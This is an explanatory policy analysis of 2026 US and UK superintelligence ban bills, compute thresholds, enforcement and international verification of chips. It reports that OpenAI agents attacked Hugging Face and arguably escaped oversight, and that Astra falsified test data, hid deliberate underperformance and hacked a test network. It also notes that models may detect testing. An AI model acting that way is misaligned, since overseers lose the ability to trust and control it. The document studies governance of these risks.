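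The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill shows how easily people confuse two purposes of a compute threshold, regulating only frontier models and catching dangerous ones. David Sacks, who has left his White House post, objected that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that small developers would struggle with costs that large ones could absorb. In October he warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His criticism is fair if the law is meant only for the frontier, but weaker if it is meant to catch dangerous models. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. If training efficiency triples each year, three years later that amount of compute would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, which is more than any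 model had then used.

Lifland and colleagues think the same threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is too high for SB 27. A company could do its AI research with models just under it and escape the lag, and perhaps the cap as well, so they want to remove or revise the exemption. This wouldn't hurt the small firms Sacks worries about if the bill still applied only to companies that spend over $1 billion on research. They also warn that SB 27 lets each developer choose how to count operations, so a company with several kinds of chip could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

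A spending test suits a law on how large companies conduct research, but it would be a poor fit for a ban on dangerous models, because a small firm's model could do as much damage as a large one's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was also sceptical of thresholds based only on general features of the developer.

Some researchers would abandon fixed compute thresholds. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that each further increase in compute will bring a smaller gain, so developers with little money will eventually be able to build AI nearly as good as the best. If so, limiting compute would not keep powerful AI rare. This is a forecast based on diminishing returns, and in 2026 a new model could still far outperform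 its predecessor, as Astra did on the Zero Energy test.

California's latest recommendations rely less on a threshold. Experts advising the state want it to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testing every model thoroughly would be expensive, though, and most are far from dangerous, so a regulator would still need a cheap way to decide which ones to examine first.

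### As a trigger or as a ban

Compute works reasonably well for deciding which models to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as an initial filter, and Ansari calls it a useful pre-screen that is not enough for regulation on its own. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests. The mistake is much more serious if exceeding the threshold is a crime. A ban on possessing any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would make every copy of Llama 3.1 405B illegal, while newer, smaller models that are better at most things would stay legal.

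The case for banning compute is strongest for training runs larger than any so far. Nobody can test such a model before it exists, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that tests cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. A compute ceiling forbids the run regardless of what the model might do. It also lets a developer tell in advance whether it is complying, which no definition of superintelligence does. But the ceiling would have to expire soon or be lowered often, because a tenfold margin lasts only about two years at the usual estimates of progress, and less than one year at MIRI's.

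A compute threshold still needs a second route to cover models that fall below it. The European Commission can designate such models based on their abilities. California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the state's definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Compute meets all three criteria well, but a test of ability is hard to apply early, so the department may have to accept that some developers will learn they are covered only after finishing a model.

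## What would the American and British bills of 2026 prohibit, and how would they be enforced at home?

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence, within about two weeks of each other. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links both to fears that increasingly powerful AI systems will escape human control. But the clauses that would affect companies first cover lesser capabilities that might lead to superintelligence.

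### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. When Sanders announced the bill, he said AI company leaders themselves acknowledge that they are losing control of their technology, according to Axios.

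The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is narrower than the one in the summary that the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, announced on 3 September. That summary also covered systems that only match human performance, so it would have banned AGI.

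A second ban applies to what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system needs only one to be illegal. According to Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
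- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions
- get round restrictions to hack into computers.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president could therefore shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly or prolong it by leaving them empty.

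After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. A board of experts would advise the department.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the state dissolves a company or revokes its right to do business.

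Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that Sanders wanted candidates to discuss the subject in that autumn's election campaign and said they "have got to start talking about it now". Democrats then won both houses, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. But the bill lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump, who told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could also veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

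Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games". But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposes it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps for years, may be necessary, but rejects a permanent ban by one country alone. He was writing about the 3 September version, before the sponsors narrowed the definition.

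Three other bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, seem more likely to pass in some form. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which they think would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. One of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. These bills would let officials decide which models are too dangerous, whereas Sanders and Casar would have Congress decide in advance by listing traits.

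### The British bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The draft ControlAI prepared before the bill reached Parliament, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't compare AI with human minds. A system with these capabilities would qualify even if it wrote bad poetry and had no long-term memory, so no court would have to average its scores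 in different subjects.

The draft deals separately with three kinds of precursor:

| Precursor | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, and anything else the minister adds | Designated providers report who uses how much |
| Skills | Hacking, acquiring money, developing weapons and other dangerous technology, and manipulating people into serious harm, all with little human direction | Nobody may set out to improve one materially, and developers must take prescribed precautions |
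| Accelerants | AI research that AI directs without a person approving each main stage in advance | Banned |

The British draft differs most from the American bill in its rule on skills. Sanders and Casar would ban a system that has a forbidden ability, whereas the British draft would ban making that ability materially better. Under the British draft, which has no offence of possession, a company could keep using a model that was already good at hacking but could not train a materially better one.

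The offence of developing superintelligence would cover recklessness as well as intent. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that someone's work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have gone ahead. A court would presume the risk if the work had materially improved one of the listed skills. Someone who acted intentionally could not argue in defence that the project was meant to do good or followed an industry code.

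The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, both for developing or running superintelligence and for banned AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continued. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, this would mean:

10% × £10 billion = £1 billion

5% × (£10 billion ÷ 365) ≈ £1.4 million a day

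The court would also have to order the forfeiture and destruction of the model's weights, its training data and the hardware involved, except for anything needed as evidence. The penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions is less clear because of a drafting error. The clause that sets the fine refers to a subsection about the minister's duty to review the rules, not the one that creates the offence. Parliament could easily correct this.

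The bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Sobel, who belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians calling for binding rules, wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security priority and to raise it during Britain's G20 presidency.

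He has also backed an amendment that would define superintelligence in law by another route. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This is a demanding test because a system must be able to do all three. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had arguably escaped oversight, but they didn't upend international stability.

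### Applying the definitions to Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on public sale since September, illustrates what the American clauses would cover. Most of the evidence in the table comes from tests and company figures discussed earlier.

| Clause | Evidence | Is Astra covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Beats people in most domains or tasks | It is far ahead in advanced mathematics, but there is no agreed list of domains to count | Disputed |
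| Could destroy or disempower humanity | It took over a simulated company network that no security team was watching | Almost certainly not |
| Trained with at least 10^25 FLOP | Leading models use roughly 10^27 | Almost certainly |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | OpenAI valued its researchers' use of AI agents in September at about twice their pay | Probably |
| Can help design weapons of mass destruction | The evidence is clearer for Claude Fable 5, whose underlying model Anthropic treats as able to help make known weapons | Unclear for Astra, probable for Fable 5 |
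| Can deceive people | It sometimes falsified data in tests, and can hide deliberate underperformance when told to | Yes |
| Can modify its own functions | An agent can rewrite the software around it, but customers don't normally give it access to its own weights | Depends on what "functions" means |
| Can hack into computers despite restrictions | It captured the Zero Energy network in all 11 completed runs | Yes |

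The definition of superintelligence would therefore hardly matter at first, because prosecutors could point to Astra's hacking and would not need to prove that it surpassed people in most domains. The clause on deceiving people is the broadest, since nearly every chatbot can write a convincing lie. Unless a court read it narrowly, it would cover many models too weak to be dangerous.

By contrast, the British draft's definition of superintelligence probably doesn't cover Astra, though its five verbs differ widely in strength. Neutralising the British army is far beyond any current system, but a model might "circumvent" the police by hiding the evidence after a theft. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes most such cases, but perhaps not a successful attack on the power grid.

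Training Astra in Britain might have been illegal, though selling or running it there would probably be legal. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never captured Zero Energy, so an expert could easily call Astra a material improvement in hacking. A court would then presume a substantial risk, and the two sides would argue over whether a reasonable developer would have continued. Under the draft, courts must consider any failure to act on warnings or test results, so prosecutors could cite OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI would answer that it had acted on the warning by tightening its security.

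The British draft would be a bigger problem for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security researchers. Training it in Britain would be an offence if the training materially improved its ability to break into systems with little human direction. A defensive purpose would be no excuse, and the draft has no licence for defenders. The draft also binds the Crown, so even the AI Security Institute would need to be careful when it builds tools that draw out a model's full hacking ability. A judge might decide that better tools reveal an ability rather than improve it, but officials would want written assurance of that because they could face a life sentence.

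The prescribed precautions could also affect ordinary products. The minister would have to regulate abilities that are likely to carry over into a listed skill. Programming is the clearest example, as Mythos Preview showed. Rules strict enough to stop programming skill from carrying over into hacking could limit how well any British-trained model could write software. The minister would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions were adequate and no stricter than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

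### The objection that today's models would be illegal

The magazine Reason mainly objects that the American bill would punish people for what a system could do, regardless of what it has done. It cites the sponsors' statements that today's models can automate AI research and hack into computers, both of which are traits listed in the bill.

The argument from hacking is stronger than the one from automated research. Reason accepts that people could debate whether Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration is "greatly" faster, but says "automate" needs no such qualification. A defence lawyer could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it, and AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August. The hacking clause leaves less room for this kind of dispute, because several models on sale can break into a well-defended test network without help.

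Undefined terms make the problem worse. Reason singles out "recursive self-improvement," but "deceive" and "functions" also need exact definitions if a prison sentence can depend on them.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This protects a developer who had no reason to expect a forbidden trait. But because each frontier company's last model was better at hacking and research than the one before, the company knows that its next may be better still, and a prosecutor could describe almost any large training run as reckless. The defence would depend on whether the risk was justified, and a jury would have little guidance on that until the department had written its rules.

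A law limited to intentional violations would have the opposite weakness. Developers don't usually set out to create a model that can hack or deceive, so a company could keep training, avoid checking the results and truthfully say that it hadn't intended to create such a model. Recklessness is a reasonable standard for such a company. The standard would be fairer if the law listed the tests a careful developer should run, and presumed that a developer who ran them and stopped at a bad result had not been reckless. The British draft does part of this. It treats failure to follow the prescribed precautions as evidence of recklessness, and gives individuals a defence if they took all reasonable steps and could not have known that they were contributing to an offence.

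When he launched the bill, Casar answered some of these worries by saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is a fair description of the pause, which would not affect a small program that looks for tumours in scans. But it doesn't address the objection to the list of traits, which has no minimum amount of compute as Reason and Roll Call describe it. Casar also said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't show that these are the right ones.

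The sponsors may intend to cover today's most capable models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control", and the sponsors think companies have started to do so. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after repairing it. But nobody has a reliable way to remove hacking skill from a model that understands software, so this would be little help for many products. If the sponsors do want today's models off the market, they could say so and give businesses a deadline for replacing them.

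### How a regulator would find a breach

The American bill would require developers to submit a plan to a regulator before training a new model. Officials could check the amount of compute, the training data and the proposed tests, but not the model's capabilities, because nobody would know them yet. A sensible approval would therefore be conditional, for example allowing training to continue only while the model scored below a stated limit on a hacking test. The sponsors want the department to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage, which would allow such tests during training.

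The British draft has no system of approvals, so officials would have to spot suspicious projects, relying mainly on companies that supply or control computing power. A designated provider would have to keep a register of its customers, how much compute each received and, as far as it knew, why. It would also regularly report its total capacity and the share going to its largest users. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips to commit an offence under the act.

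Suppose a data centre reports that one customer, whose stated purpose is translation, has gone from using 5% of the centre's capacity to 40%. If there were reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, the Home Secretary could send inspectors to the customer's offices to copy records, demand explanations and test any AI system there. The inspectors could also forbid the customer to watch the tests or keep the detailed results. This would stop the customer from training its next model to do badly on the same questions, though the model might still detect that it was being tested.

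If inspectors found a model that was good at hacking and rapidly improving, the Home Secretary could order the company to suspend the work and preserve the evidence. She could also issue a renewable emergency direction for up to six months, even if the company had broken no law. This emergency power may be the most useful in the draft, because the government could stop a dangerous project without first proving its developers' intent. However, a mistaken minister could also use it to halt a lawful business for months. Under the draft, she must consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

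Developers will often discover a forbidden ability before any inspector does. A company that finds one halfway through training can report it or keep quiet, and harsh penalties make keeping quiet more attractive. Under the draft, the main offence carries a possible life sentence, while concealing or destroying required information carries up to two years in prison, so an executive might well choose to delete the files.

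To deal with this, the draft would require the minister to set up a self-reporting scheme within six months. People who had taken prescribed precautions could then report an accidental result without being prosecuted, and someone who gave evidence about another person's offence could receive a lighter penalty. The scheme would have to protect enough companies that they would use it, but not so many that a reckless company could train whatever it liked and then avoid prosecution by reporting it.

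Staff are the other likely source, because a secret project at an AI company needs researchers, engineers and people to run the data centre, any of whom might object. The draft would let them report anonymously to the police or another law enforcement body, make retaliation a crime and grant immunity to those who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The last condition could discourage a junior engineer from reporting if they knew what was happening but had no power to stop it.

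Whistleblowers and incident reports work best together with outside testing, since inspectors can use the reports to decide where to look. Whistleblowing and incident reporting are less effective at catching gradual change. A single employee may not notice when AI begins to direct most of a company's research, and if a model slowly becomes better at deception, there is no incident to report until somebody catches it.

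### Outside assessors inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders watch their work without a law requiring it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

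OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements let outsiders see what few could see before, including models and research practices hidden from the public. METR could not have estimated Anthropic's acceleration without this access. But redactions can remove a lot, as Anthropic's cuts to that study showed, and readers then have to trust the assessor's judgment.

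A bank examiner has more power than any of these assessors. Examiners work for the state, have a legal right to see a bank's records and can start proceedings that can close it. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The announced terms don't require assessors to report possible crimes to the government, and a company that expected to be prosecuted on an assessor's evidence might stop inviting assessors.

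A legislature could solve this by making access compulsory and giving a regulator the unredacted findings, while letting companies keep trade secrets out of the public version. Parts of such a system already exist. A discussion draft from Representative Lori Trahan defines "independent verification organizations" and "critical safety incidents", according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The White House's SI Force, its body for AI policy, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. An auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it, so a ban would be safer if the regulator chose the auditors, even if the companies paid for them.

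### Models that are never released

Hawley's 2025 bill would not cover a company that used its most dangerous model only internally. Its definition of "deploy", reproduced by congress.wiki, covers giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could run a model on its own computers without deploying it. The Sanders and Casar bill would close this gap by banning the internal deployment and possession of any system with a listed trait. The British draft would ban developing or operating superintelligence, whether or not anybody sells it.

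Even so, the American approval process has a gap. A chartered company must submit its plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. Unless the department's rules said otherwise, it could use a finished model in its own research for months between those steps without further approval. This would be illegal if the model had a forbidden trait, but officials would first have to discover the trait. Requiring a second approval before any large-scale internal use would close the gap.

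Large training runs are hard to hide because they use tens of thousands of chips, which take up space and draw power. Later improvements are much easier to conceal. A company can give an approved model better tools, more processing time per answer or a little extra training on computers that also serve customers, so records of compute would barely change. To detect such improvements, an inspector would have to test the current model with its current tools and compare the results with those of the version that officials approved.

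### Open-weight models that people have already downloaded

The ban on possession would be hardest to enforce against models that anyone can copy. If a court decided that leading open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could hack despite restrictions, every American who kept a copy could be committing a crime, and so could hospitals and security teams that had downloaded one legally the year before. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish the original download retroactively, but it doesn't forbid Congress to punish people for keeping the file once the law is in force.

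Officials could remove most public copies fairly quickly. They could order hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to delete them and tell cloud companies not to run them, and most businesses would comply. But nobody has a list of private copies. DeepSeek-V3, an older model with 671 billion parameters, takes up roughly 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It fits on a few ordinary hard drives, and a single server with eight high-end AI chips can run it. Officials couldn't reliably use electricity bills or records of chip sales to find one such server among many thousands.

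A possession ban could still be worth having. It would stop respectable companies from offering the model, let police charge criminals who had it on their computers, and discourage developers from publishing a more capable one. But it would mainly burden people who obey the law. A government could reduce this unfairness by giving owners time to delete their copies or apply for a licence, and by prosecuting only those who knew what the model could do.

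The British draft would leave these owners alone unless the model was a superintelligence, since it does not ban possession and allows people to run models with precursor skills. But someone in Britain who trained an open-weight model further to make it materially better at hacking could face life imprisonment, the same maximum sentence as the head of a frontier company. Judges would have to consider the offender's role and level of control. The draft's inspectors could not enter a private home, so the police would need a warrant under other laws to search a hobbyist's home.

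Both bills would do more about future open-weight models than existing ones. A regulator can examine a model before its weights are public, and refusing to allow its release then prevents all later copies. Once the weights are public, the government can do little more than make the model harder to find and better protect the computers it might attack.

### Models run from abroad

The British draft treats work as taking place in the UK if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. A British company that rented chips in Norway would probably still be covered if its managers planned and ran the project from London. The draft would also apply to someone overseas who directed work in Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, therefore could not avoid the law by moving only its computers abroad.

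Work done wholly outside the UK is not an offence. If OpenAI trained a superintelligence in Texas, it would not break British law, even though the draft's definition refers to damage to British security. The law is less certain for people in Britain who use the system over the internet. A customer who types a request in Leeds may be "operating" the system in the everyday sense, but the calculations take place in America, and a court would have to decide whether the customer's part was substantial. The draft contains no general power to block a foreign service.

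The American bill has more practical reach than the British one because so many frontier developers, investors and chip designers are in the United States. Its ban on funding could cover an American who invested in a forbidden system, and its sponsors also want to use export controls to hinder projects abroad. Neither measure would stop a foreign company that had its own money and chips. A 20-year prison sentence would also do little to deter developers whose own government refused to extradite them.

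Both groups of sponsors accept that they need other countries to join them. Sanders and Casar would have the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements. The British draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold or help hold at least one international meeting of ministers in each half of the year.

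## Could one country check that another was keeping to a ban?

Opponents of a national ban say that a country that imposed one alone would lose its lead to a rival. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would "keep it that way", Roll Call reported.

Supporters of a ban accept much of this. In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

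China's government says it wants international cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for it. But when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). They agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council said the talks would cover "risks and benefits related to AI". The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump has decided to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over systems that would surpass people.

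Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of the reported steps would let either country inspect the other's data centres, which Congressman Ro Khanna had asked for in September.

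Supporters of a treaty reply that inspection would remove much of the reason to race. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Two countries may both prefer a joint halt to a race, but if neither can see what the other is doing, each is safer racing. If each could detect cheating early, it could stop without risking that the other would secretly get ahead. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes the same case, though Amodo sells measuring equipment for verification.

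Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose that a successful secret project is worth 10 points to a government, and that getting caught costs it 40 points in sanctions and lost trade. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught passes 20%:

0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40

But a government that believes the winner of the race wins everything might value success at 1,000 points, and the chance of detection would then have to exceed 96% to deter it. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its own citizens, would have no reason to cheat. How good the inspections must be therefore depends on what each government believes about the technology, which inspectors cannot measure.

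### Where the chips are

Most proposals start with hardware, because a few companies control its production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed 1.12 million, about 5.5% of the total, to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

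In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia.

Figures for chip ownership understate how much computing power Chinese companies can use, because these companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

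This concentration would help inspectors, since an agreement among the United States, China and a few chip-making countries would cover most of the hardware. It also makes the agreement harder to negotiate. A freeze at today's levels would preserve an American advantage that China is trying to overcome, and American officials would give up the chance to increase it.

### What inspectors would have to establish

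Under most proposals, each country would declare its large groups of AI chips and what they had been doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' job into four parts:

- The declared chips really did the work that the country reported.
- That work kept to the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no large groups of chips that it didn't declare.

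A government that wanted to cheat would choose the kind of violation that inspectors were least likely to catch. If they had a 95% chance of catching each of the first three kinds but only a 30% chance of finding a secret site, the government would build a secret site.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that go missing after manufacture | Where a country's computing power is | Counting by hand could start now |
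| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that somebody adds, removes or secretly switches on | Equipment and the layout of the site | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Re-running samples of training | False reports about how a developer made a model | Model weights, code and training data | Needs a secure site that both countries trust |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Nearly everything, if the security fails | On sale, but probably not safe against a major power |
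| Devices on network links or power supplies | Traffic or power use that doesn't fit the declared work | Everything in the traffic; much less from power readings | Early research |
| Satellite and energy data | Large undeclared sites | Little that intelligence agencies don't already collect | Usable now for large sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation, including secret research | Whatever the source knows | Usable now, with uncertain results |

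### Counting chips and watching data centres

Each new chip would be entered in a register at the factory, and its owner would report every sale and move until the chip reached a declared data centre. Inspectors would count the chips there and install cameras to make sure that none left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this low-tech approach as one of the few that governments could use immediately.

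Chips could also report their own locations. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Tokyo within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Beijing. But someone who extracted the secret key could have another device answer from the expected place, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this.

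Registering new chips leaves out the millions that companies already own. Governments would have to find those through sales records, compulsory declarations and searches. MIRI insists on finding them because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a shrinking share of the total.

### Re-running samples of training

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early method for checking what a chip is doing, which its location doesn't show. While a model trains, its developer saves occasional snapshots of the weights. A program turns each snapshot into a fingerprint, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the weights but would change if anyone altered them. Inspectors keep the fingerprints.

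Later, the inspectors pick some stretches of training at random. The developer supplies the snapshots, code and data for those stretches, and a computer checks them against the fingerprints. It then starts from one snapshot, repeats the training and compares its result with the next snapshot. The two should nearly match, but the test must allow for small differences in the chips' arithmetic. If the declared work is genuine and accounts for all the time the chips were running, they can't also have been used for a secret training run.

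The developer would be handing over its most valuable secrets, so the check would have to run in a data centre that both countries trusted. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a small trial of the underlying idea, in which Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. The trial relied on confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break in.

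### A random check of 300 chips

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. Suppose that a country secretly uses 1% of its declared chips for forbidden training, and inspectors examine 300 at random. The chance that they find at least one is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

As long as the country has many more than 300 chips, the total hardly matters, so the same sample size works for 100,000 chips or a million. But the calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of the chips, that the owner can't influence which ones they choose, and that inspecting a misused chip always reveals the misuse. It also assumes that the owner can't erase the evidence or move the work once the inspectors arrive.

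| Change to the example | Chance of finding a misused chip |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The test recognises misuse only half the time | 78% |
| The country misuses 0.1% of its chips | 26% |
| The misused chips are at an undeclared site | 0% |

Inspectors could restore the 95% chance in the third case by examining about 3,000 chips. That might be worthwhile, because 0.1% of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to China is more than 1,000 chips. Sampling would not help in the last case, however many chips inspectors examined.

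The test could also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one compliant chip in 1,000, a check of 300 compliant chips has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a second, more thorough test before accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

### Devices on chips and network links

Automatic devices could monitor compliance continuously, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on occasional visits. Building new ones into AI chips would take years, and a country might suspect that a foreign chip contained a hidden way in. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices on the network cables between chips. Older factories could make these, and experts from both countries could examine them. Harack and colleagues think governments might be able to build and install them after several months of concentrated work. This looks optimistic, since they also say many questions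 about cost, difficulty and timing remain open.

A simpler option is to limit how much data can leave a group of chips. Serving customers takes little capacity, because text is compact. A link that carries 400 kilobytes a second can transmit roughly 100,000 tokens a second. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a full set of updates at two bytes each is 800 gigabytes, which would take about 23 days to send over the same link. Training normally needs many thousands of such exchanges. However, researchers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, so the limit would have to be well below what training needs today, and it might not work indefinitely.

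*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, as raw evidence for later checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check what work a chip is doing from the electric current it draws. The current reveals much less about a company's secrets than the data entering and leaving the chips, but the paper's measurements come from only one model of Nvidia chip.

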